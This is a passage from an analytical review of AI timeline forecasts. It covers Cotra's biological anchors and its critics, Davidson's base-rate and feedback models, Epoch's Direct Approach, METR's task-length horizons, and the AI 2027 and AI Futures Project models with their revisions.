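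For people making plans, though, 23 years is a long time. A less drastic change to the weights also matters. Moving 30 percentage points of probability from requirements above $10^{35}$ FLOP to those below, in proportion to the probability already assigned to them, brings the median forward about ten years, to the early 2040s, and Cotra's evidence does not rule out such a change.

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises a review in which the economist David Roodman objected to combining the anchors by weighted average, an approach he called too ecumenical. A weighted average treats the anchors as competing hypotheses, one of which is right. But if each is partial evidence about the same unknown number, combining them should give a narrower estimate that lies between them. Suppose one anchor points to $10^{30}$ FLOP and another, equally credible, to $10^{40}$. The average puts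 half the probability near each and almost none near $10^{35}$, while combining them as evidence puts most of it there. Cotra's anchors look more like competing hypotheses, since the lifetime and evolution anchors cannot both be nearly right, but the neural network anchors have so much in common that the objection has some force.

### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in the original model) and 60% by 2050.

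Cotra revised her forecast mainly because she changed what she was forecasting. She had previously pictured AI that could automate science in general, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback and has plenty of training data, which made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had also found that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 was almost ten times too low. By the arithmetic above, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which accounts for only about two and a half years of the revision.

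Cotra's latest forecasts are for much nearer dates. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of that year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. By March she had joined METR, which measures AI abilities, and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, that her January forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

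### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued mainly that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He saw no more reason to trust a comparison in FLOP than to predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a brain runs on.

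Yudkowsky argued that the computation AGI needs depends on what researchers know. They might build it on old hardware if they understood enough, but without that understanding, even all the computation they can afford may not be enough. He expected the decisive advance to be a new method, whose computing needs cannot be extrapolated from the methods of 2020.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Moravec and others had made biological comparisons before, and had usually put the date about thirty years away. In Scott Alexander's paraphrase of the essay, Yudkowsky predicts that someone will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world, and will again put the date thirty years away. Yudkowsky rarely gives dates. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky made, not entirely seriously, with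 the economist Bryan Caplan.

Cotra's defenders had a decent answer to the historical point. In the same paraphrase, Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years, so the forecast date does not simply move later as time passes. They also denied ignoring new methods, because the model includes algorithmic progress. According to Alexander's account, they replied that the result is not very sensitive to the assumed rate of that progress. This holds for ordinary discoveries, since an unexpected tenfold gain in efficiency brings the date forward by two and a half years. But Yudkowsky had in mind a discovery that might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of a billion, which would bring the date forward by more than twenty years.

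Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, conceded more to critics. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that if trial and error on the scale of evolution would be enough to produce human-level intelligence, and developers will be able to afford something close to that this century, then it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is more than a century away. Any better method would make it come sooner.

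The anchors are best used to set an upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Most of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't undermine this use, because an upper limit requires only that brute force would eventually work, not that AI resemble a brain. But an upper limit doesn't show how much earlier AI might arrive, and Cotra's date depended on the weights she gave the anchors. The 2052 median therefore deserved much less attention than the 78% probability for the century.

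### A base rate for AGI

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded.

The classic answer to questions of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed $n$ times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at

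$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of at least one success in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is $16/81$, or about 20%.

But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. That is absurd, so Davidson replaced the starting probability. If the chance of success in the first year is $1/N$, then after $n$ failures the chance for the next year is $1/(N+n)$, and the chance of success within $m$ years is

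$$\frac{m}{N - 1 + n + m}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N = 2$. Davidson preferred a value of about 300, with anything from 100 to 1,000 plausible. He based this on how often scientists have achieved other very ambitious goals and how long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open, among other comparisons. For $N = 300$ the chance by 2036 is

$$\frac{16}{299 + 64 + 16} \approx 4\%.$$

With $N = 100$ it is 9%, and with $N = 1{,}000$ it is 1.5%. The starting date, which looks arbitrary, has little effect on Davidson's version. Assuming that serious work on AGI began only in 2000 raises his estimate from 4% to 5%, whereas it raises the estimate from Laplace's rule from 20% to 43%.

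Calendar years are a poor measure of attempts when a field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computation used for the largest AI system, as one attempt. These versions give higher probabilities, because AI was growing faster than the fields he compared it with. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

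These numbers are low because Davidson deliberately left out everything people know about how AI works and how well it is doing. They are a sensible starting point but a poor forecast, since plenty of that evidence was available by 2021. Sixty years of failure, taken alone, still justify a probability of several per cent by 2036, which counters a common argument for dismissing early dates.

### The Direct Approach

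In 2023 Epoch AI's Direct Approach, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, tried to estimate the training requirement without relying on comparisons with the human brain. It starts from how well a language model predicts human text. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because people are not fully predictable. The gap between a real model's error and a perfect model's, written $\Delta$ here, measures how far the real model's writing differs from a person's.

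A judge who knows the statistics of human writing perfectly can detect the difference by reading enough. To reach given odds of being right, the judge needs about

$$\frac{\ln(\text{odds})}{\Delta}$$

tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the gap is 0.01 per token in the natural units of information theory, it takes $\ln(20)/0.01 \approx 300$ tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1. With half the gap it takes 600. A model whose text remains indistinguishable over the length of a scientific paper could presumably write papers as good as the scientists', and so do much of their work.

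Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's error and the computation used to train it, then show that making the gap small enough takes a very large amount of computation. Halving the gap takes roughly ninety times as much under the law that DeepMind published in 2022. Epoch AI reduced the requirement because human judges are much less perceptive than an ideal judge. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI in Epoch AI's model was about 2033.

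Barnett and Besiroglu presented the requirement as an upper limit, since an AI can be useful without writing exactly like a person. But the requirement could also be too low. A scientific paper records the result of months of experiments and abandoned ideas, and a model could learn to imitate papers without being able to do the research behind them. The estimate also depends heavily on the correction for human judges, which rests on little data.

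### AI that speeds up its own development

Cotra's model assumes that spending, prices and algorithms follow smooth trends until transformative AI arrives. Davidson dropped this assumption in a 2023 report on a "compute-centric framework". He argued that chips and algorithms should improve faster as AI becomes able to do more of the work of designing them. He mainly examined how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

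The model repeats a loop for each year. Companies invest in chips and research, which increases effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks. That raises output and speeds up research, and both increase effective compute the next year.

The acceleration is small at first. If AI does 20% of the research and people spend all their time on the rest, they finish 1.25 times as fast. At 50% they finish twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. In Davidson's full model, AI labour can also partly make up for scarce human labour, and new ideas get harder to find as research goes on.

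Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need $10^{36}$ FLOP to train with 2022 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of them would need ten thousand times less. Feedback shortens the time needed to close that gap. In a simplified example where effective compute grows tenfold every two years, a ten-thousandfold increase takes eight years. If the pace doubles after each tenfold gain, it takes $2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75$ years. Davidson's median for going from 20% to full automation was about three years, with a 25% chance that it would take less than one. His median date for full automation was about 2043, earlier than Cotra's original date even though he assumed a larger training requirement than her medium-horizon anchor.

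The result depends heavily on the size of the gap between 20% and 100%, and in 2023 there was hardly any evidence about how large that gap is. It also depends on whether research speeds up in proportion to the labour available. If the number of chips limits experiments, a huge supply of automated researchers will be idle much of the time. The AI Futures Model later built on the same feedback loop.

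By 2023 Open Philanthropy had sponsored three quite different forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, one commenter recalled that only the biological anchors report had given a median about thirty years away. The base-rate report implied a much later date, and the compute-centric report a much earlier one.

### What happened to the inputs

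Cotra's forecast of computing power for 2025 was very good. She expected the largest training run to use about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This was a bold forecast in 2020, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's median superforecaster expected the most expensive run to cost only $35 million by the end of 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million.

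In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) considered most of Cotra's premises correct, including her bet that scaling up neural networks would work, but wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He traced much of the error to effective compute, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model. Alexander reports that Crox found both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated how fast effective compute grows each year.

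Cotra's three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025, much less than Epoch AI's 2024 estimates imply. Its researchers estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were reducing the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. Even with the lower figure for computation, effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

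These rates move the crossing year in the medium-horizon calculation from 2044 to 2030, with the brain estimate and the horizon unchanged. Threefold annual gains make algorithms 243 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, compared with four times at Cotra's rate. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025 is then equivalent to about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The anchor requires 250,000 times as much, which takes five years to reach at twelvefold annual growth.

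So the biology did not make the forecast late. But 2030 is still not a reliable date, because it depends on all of Cotra's guesses about what AI needs to learn. The threefold figure comes from language modelling and may not hold for skills with long horizons. Keeping up the growth in computation until 2030 would also require a single training run costing on the order of $100 billion, even if chips keep improving as they have.

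## Task-length trends and the AI 2027 scenario, 2025

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computation a capable enough AI would need, because the systems of their day could do very little work unaided. By 2025 AI could finish some programming jobs without help, so forecasters could instead extrapolate from the length of the jobs it could finish. METR, the evaluation group that Cotra later joined, measures those lengths. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* and the model that the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025 both rely heavily on METR's measurements.

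### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a skilled person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

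METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the AI's chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and for the systems METR tested it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

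OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was 22 minutes, a fifth as long, the curve gives o3 an 88% chance of completing an 11-minute task and a 36% chance of completing a 220-minute task.

People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually works several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

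The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When METR tested some of its own routine programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AIs' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So an AI with a two-hour horizon may manage only jobs that take an experienced maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Seven months or four

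In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same pace.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measurements using 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days (4.3 months), compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

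| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
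| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All the readings except GPT-2's come from the revised tasks. Some of the faster pace after 2023 comes from the revision, which lowered the readings for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the line between them. METR thinks the new set is better but admits it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

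There is another reason to be careful with the steeper line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But growth did not slow afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons grew from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months, all beyond the easy stretch.

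### From five hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 hours of work. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to learn a job and start being useful. An AI with this horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that short tasks don't require.

Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours is a convenient starting point, because it came before the measurements became very noisy. The number of doublings from there to a month is

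$$\log_2 \frac{167}{5.33} \approx 5.$$

Five doublings would take until September 2028 at 207 days each, September 2027 at 131 days, and February 2027 at 89 days. If the horizon at 80% reliability is still about five times shorter, AI needs another 2.3 doublings to reach a month at that reliability. This moves the date to January 2030 at 207 days per doubling and July 2028 at 131 days.

METR's original central estimate for the 50% horizon was mid-2029. This was later than any of the 50% dates above because it followed the seven-month doubling trend, and the newest models were already above that trend.

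Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that very few people had tried, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A plausible systematic error could make them all wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time could also be biased if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

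A greater uncertainty is whether the trend holds outside tidy software tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the rest. This gives some support to extrapolating the trend, although even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, which most real work lacks.

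### Running out of hard tasks

The logistic curve gives a good estimate of the 50% horizon only if the AI succeeds at some long tasks and fails at others. By early 2026, the best models failed hardly any of the tasks. Cotra called the task set "nearly saturated" on Planned Obsolescence and pointed to the range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by February Opus 4.6 had reached about half that.

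With so little data on the longest tasks, details of the analysis started to affect the results. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models barely changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May, was the first model to exceed the range that METR's tasks could usefully measure. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR would not give precise figures above that length. Writing longer tasks is slow, and timing people on them is expensive. If five professionals each attempt a one-month task, one data point costs five months of wages. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on measuring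 horizons by 2027.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which human completion times are estimated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about one working week and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that pace, going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month would take about two more doublings, or about seven months.

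The AIs did worse on open-ended tasks. When they designed new tests of AI for METR, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An AI company needs this kind of judgement to choose its experiments, so AI could reach a one-month horizon on checkable software tasks well before it can run research by itself.

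### Two methods behind AI 2027

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, events speed up when AI takes over coding in early 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the calculations for that step by forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive. To reach this milestone, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's later work.

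One method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, using a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent figures. The forecaster then has to decide what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic of METR chose 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set a longer horizon for METR's tasks because they are easier than real work of the same length.

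Ten years of working time is 20,000 hours, so reaching that length from 15 minutes takes $\log_2(80{,}000) \approx 16.3$ doublings. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, which takes ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it takes about six years to reach the ten-year length and less than four to reach Jurkovic's.

The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts one month because companies have better models in-house than the ones they sell. Finally, it shortens the timeline because better AI helps to develop its successor. Lifland assumed that AI would make algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at first, rising gradually to 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. A simulation repeated the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025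 to 2039.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of difficult machine-learning tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human on five of the seven tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested 2026. They then listed the ways such an AI would still fall short of a superhuman coder and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each gap. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates.

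| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
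| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(The totals are sums of medians. The median of the total would be somewhat higher, because each estimate has a long right tail.)

Lifland's 42.5 months, counted from mid-2026, end in early 2030. His published median from this method was earlier, December 2028, mostly because the simulation again sped up progress as AI did more of the research. Lifland and FutureSearch disagree most about AI working without tests or clear instructions. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times, and real projects seldom provide a score to check.

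Lifland trusted this method more because it makes the gaps explicit, whereas the other leaves them implicit in the choice of a horizon. That is an advantage, but most of the gap sizes are guesses whose ranges span a factor of ten or more, so the longer calculation contains little more evidence than the short one. All three parties then adjusted the results for influences outside the models, and their final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

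### Superexponential growth

An exponential trend doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the growth is superexponential. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, even before counting any help from AI in research. In these cases their model made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, so that $n$ doublings take

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months.}$$

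The total never exceeds 45 months, however large $n$ gets. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, which is December 2028 if counted from March 2025.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | December 2028 |

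The higher the requirement, the more the shape of the curve matters. Assuming superexponential growth instead of a constant doubling time brings Jurkovic's date forward by 16 months and Lifland's by three years. These dates leave out the speedup from AI research, which matters about as much as the curve's shape. With that speedup and the smaller adjustments included, Lifland's central inputs gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for a constant doubling time.

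Lifland and Jurkovic's main reason to expect superexponential growth is that long tasks may not require many new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may require learning to plan. The faster doubling since 2024 is also consistent with superexponential growth. A more abstract argument, which the AI Futures Project later emphasised, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential.

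None of this is strong evidence for the years in question. Kokotajlo himself leaned towards another explanation of the faster doubling, which is that in 2024 companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. They cannot keep increasing that spending so fast once it makes up most of the training budget. The argument about infinity also has a problem, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. An AI could beat every human at ten-year tasks and still fail most of them, which would put its 50% horizon below ten years. When METR compared curves on its data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

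### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the equations and code. titotal first wrote the superexponential curve as a function of time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2 / \ln(1-\alpha)}$$

$H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T_0$ the first doubling time, and $\alpha$ the fraction by which each doubling shortens, here 0.1. The curve reaches infinity at $t = T_0/\alpha$, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. An AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still become superhuman by then. A Reddit user ran a similar test, cutting the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

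Lifland answers the nanosecond test by arguing that doublings get easier mainly at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the chance that the superexponential curve already applies. In May 2025, after earlier comments from others, he had changed the model so that this chance rises as horizons grow. But his answer does not justify the value of $\alpha$. Nobody had given a reason for setting it at 10%, and the original model treated it as exactly known, although changing it to 5% would increase the time to an infinite horizon from 45 months to 90.

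titotal also ran the model backwards. Its rule for how AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. So the model contradicted its inputs, and the median curves did not match METR's past data well either.

To show how little one can conclude from that data, titotal fitted two other curves to it, each with three parameters. They fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal thought 11 data points were too few to justify using a model with nine or more parameters instead of a simple exponential.

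A more embarrassing problem with the RE-Bench method was that the simulation used dates each forecaster had chosen by judgement, not those from the logistic curve that Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting to past scores. Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than the fitted ones. The fit also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, a third above the best human score. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve suggested that AI had almost reached it already.

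Finally, a graph that the team had shared widely as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, and the version on the website showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project apologised for the graph and agreed that it did not represent a typical run. The team dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth, based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, which titotal had shown to point the other way if anything. The team also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, but defended guessing the benchmark's maximum score because the alternative was no fit at all.

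More generally, they defended using judgement where data is lacking. In a disclaimer added in December, they wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. This is a reasonable defence of forecasting, but in making it they also conceded much of titotal's case, which was largely that the presentation made guesses look like measurements. 2027 may still have been a reasonable guess, since titotal's two curves show only that the data did not support it over 2035.

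Some of the corrections were large. Lifland's May update moved the trend method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the gaps method's from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest single change, which moved the trend method's median by 13 months, accounted for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Later the team found a bug in how the code calculated the growth of research speedups. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months.

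### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. Its structure resembles Cotra's, with METR's measurements in place of the biological anchors. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires. It then simulates when the leading company will reach that amount.

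Several inputs determine how fast effective compute grows. The company divides its computing power among training, experiments and running AI workers. Human researchers and AI coders write and run the experiments, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The results make algorithms more efficient, which improves the AI coders, as in Davidson's feedback loop. Computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, as companies reach limits on chips, money, energy and recruitment.

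After coding is fully automated, experiments become the main constraint, and further acceleration depends on AI developing research taste. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had assumed that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of research speed would take about 30% less time than the last. This is the same mathematics as a superexponential horizon, and it leads to superintelligence quickly. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, although doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year.

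To compare the new model with the old one, the group ran both with Lifland's median inputs and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old trend method gave January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, 3.25 to five years later. The group broke down the five-year difference from the January 2027 date as follows.

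| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

Most of the delay therefore came from fixing the model rather than from disappointing AI progress. The main new evidence, that 80% horizons grew more slowly than Lifland had expected, accounts for 0.6 years of the delay.

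Part of the two-year item comes from diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research doubled the pace of software progress for as long as the speedup lasted. Suppose instead that each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same improvement, and that the total normally doubles every two years. If AI then permanently doubles the speed of research, the total eventually becomes twice what it would have been. The company ends up one doubling, or two years, ahead, but goes back to improving at the old pace. Progress stays faster only if the speedup keeps growing. The rest of the two years comes from smaller speedups in the period before full automation, and the bug accounts for about half of that part. The new model still uses a superexponential curve by default, so titotal's complaint about research speedups turned out to matter more than the one about infinity.

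That choice still has a large effect on the date. Kokotajlo reported that using a plain exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But with the recent doubling time of about four months, even the exponential gave 2030.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland's version had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

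Kokotajlo was also "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend. He called it the best single source of evidence, but he did not know whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. At 4.3 months per doubling, the trend would reach those two horizons almost four years apart. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, if anyone had measured that every six months for the past few years.

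## Forecasts from AI speeding up AI research, 2026

In 2026 forecasters began to base dates on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which is close to what Kokotajlo had wanted to extrapolate. This speedup is more directly connected to automated research than the length of a benchmark task is, but it is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from inside a few companies. The AI Futures Project decided that 2027 was the likely year after all because of one such measurement, which METR published in November.

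### The uplift method

The group's first forecasts of the year still relied on METR's time horizons. In April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody can measure that requirement, so the second cut was a judgment, and on a plain exponential trend it moves the forecast about six months earlier.

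By August the group wanted a method that depended less on that number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at a leading AI company. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the benefit from AI is the uplift minus one. They assume that this benefit doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is $u_0$ today, the benefit doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of $u^*$, the wait is

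$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1} \text{ months.}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The benefit (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

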